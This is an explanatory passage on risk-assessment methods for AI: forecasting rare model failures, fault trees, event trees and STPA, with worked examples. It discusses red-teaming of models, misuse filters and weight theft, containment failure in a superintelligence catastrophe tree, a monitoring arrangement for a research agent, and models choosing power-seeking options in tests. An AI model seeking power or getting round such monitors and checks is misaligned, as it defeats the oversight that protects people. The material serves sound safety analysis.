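Automated red teaming searches more aggressively, concentrating on the inputs that best make the model fail. Eshra and colleagues object that this shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) add that such a search can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss behaviour that does matter, by searching the wrong kind of input or settling on a local optimum.

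Jones and colleagues instead forecast rare behaviour from a small random sample of queries. Language models choose their answers partly at random, so a query that looks safe may still have a small chance of producing a bad answer. If *pᵢ* is that chance for query *i*, the chance of at least one bad answer among *n* queries is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

If each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of producing at least one, while a deployment that handles 100,000 queries has a 63% chance.

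Some queries are much riskier than others, so Jones and colleagues estimate how the risk of the worst query grows with the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in the sample, on a scale where extreme-value theory predicts a straight line. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the fitted line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the worst of 10,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 460 and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

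They tested this on Claude models from 2024, forecasting how likely the models were to reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The new method's forecasts of the worst query's risk were typically wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the other method. As with Gupta and Deo's network, it helped to model the extremes separately from the ordinary cases.

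In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that gave a model a role, such as sales or medical assistant. They forecast the highest probability that the model would choose a harmful option, such as gaining more power, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the standard curve. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in more open-ended work.

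The forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, but real systems handle billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also assumed that queries in deployment would be the same kind as those in the test, which won't hold if users find new uses for the model or try to defeat it.

Later researchers have tried to measure rare behaviour directly. Eshra and colleagues use a fixed rule to turn random numbers into prompts, so every prompt has a known source and the resulting distribution serves as the reference. They then approach the failure in stages, using a technique engineers developed for rare structural failures. They draw a first sample, keep the most severe cases, explore around them to build a new sample, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth three times and 30% of the final sample reaches the failure point, the estimated probability of failure is 1/10 × 1/10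 × 1/10 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

Eshra and colleagues produced and measured extreme cases in ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The models wrote far too much or, in the case of the open models, kept repeating themselves, which was wasteful rather than dangerous. The estimates varied substantially with the rule for generating prompts, so the researchers say they are suitable for comparing models under the same rule, but not for predicting how often users will see the behaviour.

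*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one particular query. The researchers sample answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, then correct for the difference. An answer that is 2,000 times as likely from the less safe version counts for 1/2,000. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful answer.

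### When a search finds nothing

A failure that a search finds is easy to check, because anyone with the simulator or the model can rerun the scenario. It is much harder to know what to conclude when the search finds nothing.

If a search tests *n* independent random samples from the reference distribution and finds no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 trials, that is 1 in 1,000. This may be good enough for a system that someone uses once a week, but one that handles a million queries a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. The limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

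A directed search isn't limited by how rare a failure is, because it doesn't sample scenarios in proportion to their probability. But it may try ten million scenarios in the wrong region, and more computing time helps only if the search can reach the failure.

Testers could check how good a search is by planting known failures in the system and counting how many the search finds. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the system has a serious undiscovered failure. If the search finds 90% of the planted failures and would find a real one just as often, then finding no real failure lowers that chance to 9%. If it finds only 30%, the chance falls only to 41%. But testers can only plant failures they have already thought of, and the search may be much worse at finding others.

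## How does a fault tree work back from an AI catastrophe?

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes the failure at the top of a page, lists its immediate causes underneath, and breaks down each cause in the same way until more detail would not be useful. This takes only people who understand the system, whereas a search program needs a simulator or a model it can run. A fault tree can therefore cover failures that involve thieves and hospitals as well as software.

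Boeing credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with devising fault tree analysis in 1962, and then used it on Minuteman, a nuclear missile. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, on nuclear power, as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of catastrophe in a complex system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the study, later issued the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). The handbook compares the analyst to Sherlock Holmes, who starts from the evidence of a crime and reconstructs the events that led to it.

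### Gates and cut sets

The failure at the root of the tree is called the top event, and the causes that the analyst doesn't break down further are called basic events. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate means that all the lower events must happen to cause the one above, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) gives a small example from Utrecht, where an underwater camera films fish in front of a canal lock. People watching online can ring a virtual doorbell to alert the lock operator, who can also watch the film directly. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails OR if nobody raises the alert. The second happens only if the public AND the operator both fail to act.

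A cut set is any combination of basic events that causes the top event. A cut set is minimal if every event in it is needed to cause the top event. The fish doorbell has two minimal cut sets: a power failure alone, and inaction by both the public and the operator. A power failure combined with an inattentive operator is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal, because the power failure alone would keep the lock shut.

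Minimal cut sets do for yes-or-no events what the edge of the failure set did for the invented lender. They mark where failure begins, and anything worse is also a failure. (This holds for trees with only AND and OR gates, in which an extra fault never repairs the system.)

### A hospital network shut down with a model's help

Suppose a criminal group wants to use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computer network. If the group used a model hosted on the developer's computers, it would have to get past all three of the developer's checks against misuse: a filter on requests, a filter on answers and a review of suspicious accounts. Or the group could steal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on its own computers without those checks. Either way, the hospital's defences would also have to fail.

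With invented probabilities, the tree looks like this:

- **Hospital network shut down** (AND)
  - Hospital's defences fail: 0.3
  - Group gets the model's help (OR)
    - All three checks miss (AND)
      - Request filter misses: 0.1
      - Answer filter misses: 0.05
      - Account review misses: 0.2
    - Group steals the weights: 0.01

To find the minimal cut sets, start at the top and replace each gate with the events below it. The shutdown requires failed defences and the model's help. The help comes from the hosted model or from stolen weights, which gives two combinations:

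- the hospital's defences fail and all three checks miss (four basic events)
- the hospital's defences fail and the group steals the weights (two basic events)

Five basic events can combine in 32 ways, and nine of those combinations shut down the network. Each of the nine contains at least one of these two cut sets.

The probabilities apply to a single attack in which the group asks the hosted model once. If the basic events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate takes 1 minus the chance that none of them happens. Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, set out both formulas, which give:

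- all three checks miss: 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001
- the group gets help: 1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.01) = 0.01099
- the network shuts down: 0.3 × 0.01099 ≈ 0.0033, or about 1 in 300

The cut set with stolen weights has a probability of 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, which is about 91% of the total probability, and the three checks do nothing to prevent the theft. The cut set with the three checks has a probability of 0.0003, but this estimate would be too low if the checks shared a weakness.

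The developer can use the tree to compare improvements:

| Improvement | Chance of shutdown | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00330 | – |
| Halve the chance that the request filter misses | 0.00315 | 5% |
| Make all three checks perfect | 0.00300 | 9% |
| Halve the chance of theft | 0.00180 | 45% |
| Halve the chance that the hospital's defences fail | 0.00165 | 50% |

A developer who spent the whole safety budget on the checks could reduce the risk by at most 9%. The table assumes that the group doesn't react, although a group that couldn't steal the weights might try harder to get past the checks.

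### Running the tree forwards

An event tree starts with an initiating event and follows it forwards, splitting at each safeguard into the case where it works and the case where it fails. In a tree that starts with the group's request to the hosted model, the request filter stops 90% of these requests, the answer filter another 9.5%, and the account review 0.4%. The remaining 0.1% reach the hospital, whose defences fail in three cases out of ten, so 0.03% of requests end in a shutdown, which matches the 0.0003 from the fault tree.

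The event tree also shows how much each safeguard contributes. But it begins with a request, so it leaves out the theft of the weights. The analyst would have to think of the theft separately and draw another event tree for it. An analyst building the fault tree is more likely to think of the theft, because the next step down from "the group gets the model's help" is to list every way the group could get that help.

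A fault tree covers only one outcome. Thieves with a model's weights could do much besides attacking a hospital, and an event tree that starts with the theft can branch into all of it. Analysts therefore often use both. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe the usual combination, in which an event tree follows the accident and fault trees give the probability that each safety system fails along the way.

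### A tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, published in a journal the following year, drew an early fault tree for AI. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Six conditions must all hold:

- superintelligence through repeated self-improvement is possible
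- people build a "seed AI" that can start the process
- attempts to contain the AI fail
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals

They assigned no probabilities, because they considered many of the values highly uncertain. Parts of the tree are now dated, such as a detailed branch on emulating a whole human brain. Another branch has aged better. It describes an AI that is worse than people at most things but good at coding and AI research.

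Barrett and Baum were unsure even about some of the gates. They list four kinds of safety measure that designers could build in before self-improvement begins: safe goals, stable goals, openness to further training, and anything else. If any one of these is enough to make the AI's goals safe, all four must fail before the goals become unsafe, so the gate is an AND. If the AI needs all four, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, so the gate is an OR. Barrett and Baum label it "AND/OR?" and suggest putting a probability on each version. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. Better estimates for the individual measures would therefore be of little use until somebody settled which gate is right.

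Their tree is still useful without numbers. All six conditions sit under AND gates, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. The tree also helps locate disagreements. Two people may both dismiss the danger, one because they think superintelligence is impossible and the other because they expect containment to work, so different evidence would change each of their minds.

An analyst can also turn a fault tree into a success tree, which shows what would guarantee that the top event doesn't happen. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), recommends this as another view of the same information. The hospital's network stays up if its defences hold, or if the weights are safe and at least one of the three checks works. Even without probabilities, this shows the developer that it has to protect the weights however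 good its checks are.

Drawing the gates also exposes loose reasoning, because the analyst has to decide how the causes combine. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree in which an AI-enabled disinformation campaign destabilises an election. The causes they list are convincing fake media AND human overseers who fail to detect it OR precise targeting of persuadable voters OR amplification by a platform's algorithms. The list has no brackets, so under the usual convention of applying AND before OR, amplification alone would destabilise the election. Touzet and colleagues probably mean that undetected fakes also have to reach voters, through either targeting or amplification.

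### Where the numbers come from

Engineers can often use the records of similar parts to estimate how likely a valve or pump is to fail. AI developers have few such records. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as "nascent" compared with established practice in other safety-critical industries.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad probability bands instead of exact probabilities. Assessors work both forwards and backwards. Working backwards from a harm such as mass manipulation of society, they find that it requires advanced psychological modelling, which in turn requires sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. They look for both in the AI system, then choose a likelihood band for the scenario using test results, theoretical models and their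 own judgement.

If the chance of theft in the hospital example were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the total would rise from 0.0033 to 0.0063. Both totals fall in a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so the assessors wouldn't need to decide which chance of theft was right.

The research organisation SaferAI went further in a set of papers in December 2025. Touzet and colleagues reviewed the available methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to estimate annual damage by multiplying four numbers for each scenario: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage from a success. If 50 groups each attacked a hospital twice a year, each attack had a 0.33% chance of shutting it down, and a shutdown cost $30 million, the expected damage would be about $10 million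 a year.

In fault-tree terms, each of these scenarios is roughly one cut set, because every step has to succeed. The method replaces the OR gates with a list of separate scenarios, so a route that isn't on the list doesn't count towards the total. Murray and colleagues give every input a most likely value and a range, then draw thousands of random combinations from the ranges (Monte Carlo simulation) to get a distribution of possible damage.

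A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers first used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk from attacks that make little or no use of AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how much AI would add to the risk in one scenario. They did this in a Delphi study, in which experts see a summary of one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. To produce more estimates, the researchers experimented with using language models in place of the experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

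Experts also supplied the numbers in an earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). As Touzet and colleagues describe it, cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly hard tasks that a model could solve, and estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. The study argues that early AI risk models have to rely on expert judgement because many of the risks have no precedent, and notes that the nuclear regulator uses it too. But a nuclear expert who estimates the risk of a rare accident knows how reactors behave in normal use, and nobody has comparable experience with a newly released AI model.

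Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, compare SaferAI's scenarios with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. They don't offer a complete risk model of their own, and they list how to check any such model against reality as one of their open questions.

### Objections to fault trees

The most serious objection is that a fault tree contains only the failures somebody thought of. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that it covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. Vesely and colleagues warn that an absurdly low probability of failure means the system will fail "in a way not considered".

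Better safeguards can make such an omission worse. If the hospital analyst had forgotten about stolen weights, the calculated chance of a shutdown would have been 0.0003, which is 11 times too low. Suppose the developer then adds a fourth independent check that misses one attack in ten. The estimate from the incomplete tree drops to 0.00003, but the true figure falls only from 0.0033 to 0.0030, so the estimate is now about 100 times too low.

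Barrett and Baum address this problem with catch-all branches such as "other seed AI". These remind readers that the list is incomplete, but nobody knows what probability to give them. If the hospital analyst added "other ways of getting help" with a probability of 0.01, the total would nearly double without any evidence for the new number. Wisakanto and colleagues prompt assessors with a long classification of AI capabilities, knowledge and means of access. For each one, the assessors consider what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be. This should reveal more branches, though psychologists' experiments suggest that people easily overlook what is missing from a tree.

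Wisakanto and colleagues point out another difficulty, this one specific to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but they can't divide a neural network that way, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never imagined. This matters much more for a catastrophe that starts with the model's own decisions than for one in which people misuse the model, because the causes an analyst would most like to break down are inside the network. In the hospital tree, which covers misuse, the model is a single source of help, and the analyst doesn't need to know how it works inside.

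Critics can also object that the probabilities are invented. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to check their models against, and Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise. Both groups answer that a number can at least be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none follows, its builders can look for the mistake, but a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

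An analyst can also use ranges for uncertain inputs. Dang and colleagues use the fact that raising the probability of a basic event never lowers the probability of the top event, so setting every input to its lowest value gives the lowest probability of the top event, and setting every input to its highest value gives the highest. Suppose the chance of stolen weights is between 0.001 and 0.05, with the other inputs unchanged. The chance of a shutdown then runs from 0.0006 to 0.015, a 25-fold range that is too wide for a reliable estimate of the damage. But theft accounts for at least half of the risk at the bottom of the range and 98% at the top, so the developer should protect the weights in either case.

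Managers may still reject the answer. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo programme found an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. This discouraged NASA from making similar calculations until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Another limitation is that every event in a standard tree either happens or doesn't. A real model might refuse to write an attack program but explain a useful part of one. The analyst can add partial help as a separate event. If the checks let partial help through in 1 attack in 50, and the hospital's defences then fail 1 time in 10, this adds 0.002 to the chance of a shutdown. The original tree therefore missed more than a third of the risk. The top event also needs a threshold, because a network could be down for ten minutes or for a month. Each refinement makes the tree more accurate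 but gives the analyst more probabilities to estimate.

Standard gates also ignore the order of events, which matters because stolen weights can't help the group if the theft comes after the attack. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe special gates for events that must happen in sequence, and ways to cut feedback loops so that an event doesn't appear among its own causes.

Repeated attempts are harder to handle. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers learn from failure, so a hundred failed attempts make the next one more dangerous. Even without learning, if the group can ask the hosted model 100 times, with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success each time, its chance of getting help that way is about 9.5%. The chance of a shutdown then rises from 0.0033 to about 0.031, and over 90% of it comes from attacks that get past the three checks. In that case, the developer should prioritize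 improving the checks or limiting how often anyone can try.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers fault trees, event trees and quantitative models, but chooses STPA and two other methods instead. One of these three looks for danger that builds up gradually through variations in ordinary work, without any distinct failure. An analyst would have trouble putting that in a fault tree, because there may be no faulty part to list as a basic event.

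## How can a system fail when every part works?

A system can fail when every part works if the parts are incompatible. In coastal Washington state, where many people travel by car ferry, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries and the devices all worked as designed, but when the ferries carried some of these cars across the water, the devices disabled them. Nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

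Leveson and Thomas use this example in *STPA Handbook* (2018) to explain why engineers need a method that looks beyond broken parts. They also describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as it landed. Unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors, which was normal, but nobody had mentioned this in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

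A fault tree can include an event like this, but an analyst who is looking for faulty parts may not think of it. STPA rests on a theory of accidents that Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. In this theory, safety depends on keeping a system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not anything breaks. Analysts start from a loss, as in a reverse stress test, and work back through the instructions that people and machines give one another.

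### An emergency department in four steps

Suppose an emergency department uses an AI system to score patients' urgency from 0 to 100, and nurses call patients in order of score. The system scores older patients with infections 20 points too low, so the managers have told nurses to add 20 points for those patients. The developer then releases an update that corrects the error. Here is what happens to two patients who arrive together:

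| | Older patient with an infection | Patient with chest pain | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True urgency | 60 | 70 | Chest pain |
| Old model alone | 40 | 70 | Chest pain |
| Old model and nurses' 20 points | 60 | 70 | Chest pain |
| New model alone | 60 | 70 | Chest pain |
| New model and nurses' 20 points | 80 | 70 | Infection |

After the update, the patient with chest pain has to wait and dies of a heart attack. Yet the new model gives accurate scores, and the nurses follow their rule. The developer's update process requires each new version to score past patients more accurately than the last, and this one does.

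A critic could fairly say that the specification for the update process should have required the developer to warn the hospital, but checking whether the developer had met the specification would not reveal that omission.

In the first step of STPA, analysts name the losses and the hazards. A loss is anything the people involved find unacceptable, here a patient's death from late treatment. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. In the emergency department, the hazard is that a patient waits longer than their condition allows. This wait is a hazard even though most patients survive it, because one of them could be having a heart attack. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that no patient may wait longer than their condition allows.

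In the second step, they draw who directs whom and what feedback comes back:

| Who directs | Whom or what | How | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Nurses | Rule for changing scores | Average waiting times |
| Nurses | Queue | Final scores | Patients' symptoms and the AI system's scores |
| Developer | AI system | Updates | Past scores and diagnoses |

Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing this diagram can make a flaw obvious. Here, the developer never learns that nurses change the scores. Managers also get poor feedback, because swapping two patients who need equally long treatment leaves the average wait unchanged.

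The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are instructions that would lead to a hazard under particular conditions. Analysts check each instruction for four kinds of problem. For the managers' rule, they might find these:

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | Managers set no rule while the old model is in use |
| Given wrongly | The rule adds 5 points instead of 20 |
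| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Managers introduce the rule months after the old model |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Managers keep the rule after the update |

Each entry has to state the conditions, because the same rule that protected patients before the update endangers them afterwards.

In the fourth step, analysts build loss scenarios, which explain why someone would give the unsafe instruction. Here, the managers keep the rule because they think the model still scores older patients too low. They think so because the developer, not knowing about the rule, reported only that the new version was more accurate overall. Analysts also look for cases in which the right instruction has no effect. For example, the managers might withdraw the rule without the night shift hearing about it.

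The analysts then turn the scenarios into requirements. The developer might have to report which groups of patients will get different scores. Before accepting an update, the hospital might have to rerun past cases with both the new scores and the nurses' rule, which would reveal the double correction.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three kinds of AI system: a model that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Rismani led the analyses, drawing on published work, meetings with developers and, for the image generators, eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

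The sepsis model, from a hospital in the Netherlands, is the closest to the emergency department. It was running in the background for research, and doctors were not yet using its alarms. One hazard was that the training data might include measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model could do well in tests by relying on these measurements, yet give doctors little warning beyond what they already suspected.

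Rismani and colleagues also had to draw two versions of the diagram for the model's use on the ward. An alarm is only feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the AI system is directing the doctors. Whether staff may overrule the system also matters in the emergency department, where forbidding nurses to change the scores would have prevented the double correction but left older patients with infections scored 20 points too low until the update.

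Rismani and colleagues argue that an audit of the sepsis model alone could show acceptable accuracy and still miss the danger that a doctor trusts an alarm too much or misreads it. This is a convincing argument against testing only the model, but it doesn't show that STPA found anything other methods had missed. The researchers didn't run such an audit for comparison, and an experienced doctor might well have raised the same danger without STPA.

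Their more distinctive finding is a group of losses that occur when a developer retrains or updates a model, or people put it to new uses, and the existing safeguards no longer fit. Analysts have usually applied STPA to systems whose abilities stay fixed, so they could easily overlook these losses. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* turns a similar concern into a constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed what the deployed model can do. A developer that checks its safeguards once a year could break this constraint with its next update.

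Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studied a monitoring arrangement for an AI agent that helps with a company's own research. Mylius started from a published outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Mylius then listed 18 hazards, followed one through the arrangement, and traced four unsafe actions back to their causes.

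Some causes were technical, such as a software bug, and others were human or organisational. For example, the outline assumed that a human reviewer's judgement would be reliable, and security staff might lack the authority to stop work the company urgently wanted to finish. A test of how often a monitor detects bad behaviour would not reveal that nobody has the authority to act on its warnings.

This is limited evidence that STPA beats other methods. The outline was not meant to be exhaustive, as Mylius acknowledges, so almost any careful review would have added to it. Mylius also says that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The analysis covered a published description rather than a real company's system. Mylius recommends that AI companies run a small trial of STPA, record its cost and compare the results with those of their current methods.

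### How complete is the analysis?

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe action "provably complete". That is reasonable for the categories, because someone either gives an instruction or doesn't, and an instruction can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But analysts can still miss unsafe actions, because they also have to think of the conditions that make each one unsafe. A diagram with 20 instructions leads to 80 questions, and if ten yes-or-no conditions might matter, each question has 1,024 versions, for a total of more than 80,000. In the emergency department, for example, an analyst who considered only the current model would decide that keeping the managers' rule was safe.

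The result also depends on where analysts draw the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that the system's designers have some control over. But the hospital controls the nurses' rule and the developer controls the update, so both could follow this advice, each analysing only what it controls, and miss the double correction. Rismani and colleagues recommend drawing several boundaries and connecting them through the instructions and feedback that cross them. This would help in the emergency department if the hospital and the developer were willing to show each other how they work.

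Rismani and colleagues concede that a diagram of instructions and feedback can't fully capture joint decisions or social influence. For example, if nurses avoid changing scores because a senior doctor dislikes it, there may be no instruction to include in the diagram.

Different analysts can therefore reach different results from the same facts, and even one analyst may not be consistent. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* reports only weak to moderate stability and accuracy for STPA and two other methods. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton had 30 experts use three methods for investigating past accidents, including CAST, which rests on the same theory as STPA. CAST produced the most agreement among the experts, but that agreement was still only weak to moderate.

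Proponents have several answers. Leveson and Thomas say that a mistake about who directs whom usually does little harm. If an analyst labels an instruction as feedback, the third step will miss the danger of it arriving late, but the fourth step covers late feedback and should catch it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for loss scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers look for gaps.

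Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. There is some evidence for this from a related method. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals did poorly but their combined results were much better. If three analysts each independently found 40% of the hazards, together they would find 78%. They would find fewer if they shared training and an incomplete diagram.

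### Too many scenarios and no probabilities

STPA can produce more results than a team can use. Rismani and colleagues found 33 unsafe actions across the three parts of the sepsis study, and they write in their guidelines that it is usually easy to find two to five loss scenarios for each. At that rate, one fairly simple model would produce 66 to 165 scenarios. Analysts also have to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists to catch it, so the list doesn't separate dangers with good protection from those with none.

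Leveson and Thomas recommend ranking the results by the losses they could cause, and Mylius suggests analysing only the most important loss first. Ranking works only if the hazards could cause different losses. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a form of radiotherapy, all 12 hazards could damage the department's reputation, so a manager who cared most about reputation could not use that loss to rank them.

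To show that the work takes a manageable amount of staff time, Mylius cites a Google trial on the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that, had they been discovered earlier, would probably not have gone on to cause at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the claim about prevented incidents is a judgement made in hindsight, and one of the trial's two authors, Thomas, also helped write the STPA handbook.

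Language models could do some of the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that STPA's use is limited by its cost rather than its value, and describes a tool that uses a language model to carry out the analysis. When the researchers applied STPA to the tool itself, they found that it could email a report with unresolved errors, and that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system. A faster tool also produces more scenarios for people to review.

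The lack of probabilities is deliberate. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people don't fail at random, known rates as valves do, and that people are bad at estimating rare events. They have seen teams on real projects dismiss a hazard as extremely unlikely when there was a plausible way for it to happen. They also mention an aircraft battery manufacturer that expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

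These are good reasons to distrust precise figures, but a hospital with 100 scenarios and money for five repairs still has to choose. It can sometimes get a useful rough estimate of how often a scenario would occur with little work. Here, it could take the scenario from STPA, rerun last year's cases with the new scores and the nurses' rule, and count the patients who would have waited too long. For an event that has never happened, the hospital would have to use a rough ranking, as the FSA let firms do.

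### A patient who games the queue

Leveson and Thomas say that analysts can cover deliberate attacks by also considering, in each scenario, that an opponent might falsify, block or intercept the feedback or the instructions. Proponents can also point out that *RL-STPA* (2026) describes STPA as a worst-case method. Analysts keep a weakness in the analysis even if it is unlikely to arise by chance, which is useful when someone may be looking for it.

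But the diagram doesn't represent what the opponent wants or how they would respond to a new safeguard. Suppose an older patient with a sprained wrist learns about the extra 20 points and pretends to have an infection. An analyst who considers false feedback may well find this, and the hospital may then require nurses to check for a fever before adding the points. The patient could claim chest pain instead. To anticipate that, the analyst would have to repeat the steps from the patient's point of view, with the new check in place.

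## Do people find more causes when they start from the failure?

People usually list more causes when they assume a failure has already happened, but there is much less evidence that they list better ones. This matters for reverse stress tests, fault trees and STPA because all three depend on somebody thinking of the right cause.

### The 30% claim

*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. The first group gave about 30% more reasons for the event, according to *The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the research. Advocates of backward reasoning often say, based on this figure, that imagining a failure makes people 30% better at foreseeing its causes, but Mitchell and colleagues didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

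In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein turned this into a claim about accuracy, writing that the technique improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. This isn't a fair reading of the experiment, which didn't measure that ability. To do so, researchers would have had to wait for the outcome, establish what caused it, and check who had named those causes beforehand.

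Suppose a team lists 10 possible causes of failure in an ordinary discussion and 13 when it assumes the failure has happened. If it has time to deal with five and picks the same five either way, the longer list makes no difference. The exercise helps only if the team recognises that one of the three extra causes is serious.

The increase is plausible. People asked why a plan might fail can stop looking for causes early by deciding that it probably won't, but they can't do that when they are told to assume it has failed.

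### Saying what people already know

Klein's article describes the premortem, the exercise that the Federal Reserve suggested to supervisors after SVB collapsed. The leader tells the team that its project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including any they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the project manager uses the full list to strengthen the plan.

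In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software to help military planners with air campaigns. A member who had said nothing until then pointed out during the premortem that the software wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this, but had been reluctant to mention it.

The premortem here gave people a reason to mention a problem and a remedy they already knew about, but it didn't help anyone think of a new cause. That could be just as useful in a bank whose staff hesitate to give managers bad news. But Klein chose the example to promote the method, and most experiments can't test this benefit because students who judge an invented plan don't risk upsetting a boss.

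### Lower confidence is not better foresight

Many experiments on premortems measure how confident people are in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

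In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students. The students considered a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group's confidence differed from that of the students who did the unrelated task. In a second experiment, students who did the premortem in groups were no less confident afterwards than those who did it alone, though with only 43 students the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

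Keysor and colleagues conclude that the premortem led to better ideas, but they report results only for confidence and for how well students felt they understood the plan.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. If a plan has a 70% chance of success, a team that lowers its estimate from 85% to 70% becomes more accurate, but one that lowers it from 70% to 55% becomes less accurate. The students judged plans on paper, so there were no outcomes to check their estimates against. People are often overconfident about their plans, so lowering their confidence probably makes them more accurate more often than not, but these experiments don't establish that.

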